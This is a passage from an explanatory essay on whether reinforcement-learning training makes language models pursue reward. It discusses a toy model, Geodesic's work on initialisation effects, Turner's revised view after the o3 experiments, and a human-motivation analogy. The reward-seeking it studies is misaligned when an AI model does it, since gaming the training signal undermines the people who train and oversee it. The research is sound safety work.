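In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the diversity by about the same factor. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* focuses on the starting point and describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's dispositions before reinforcement learning affect what training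 amplifies.

Turner now thinks his main mistake was also about the starting point. He had not appreciated that a language model would already have the concept of reward from pretraining before reinforcement learning began. A model that can think about reward can base decisions on it, and training can then reinforce it for doing so. Turner found the experiments on o3 convincing, and wrote in 2026 that reward might become a primary target for AI systems, not just the secondary one he had expected in 2022.

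Turner still maintains that reward is not by definition what a trained model pursues. A similar distinction arises in work on human motivation. De Font Reaulx asks what could play the role of reward in people, and finds that it would have to meet two opposing demands. It should be a signal that the brain learns from and that is simple enough to be innate, and it should also be what a person is basically trying to achieve. Turner's point is that a system can learn from a signal without trying to achieve it. Some people know what reinforces their behavior and don't pursue it, so the equations of reinforcement learning don't by themselves show that a trained model will pursue reward.
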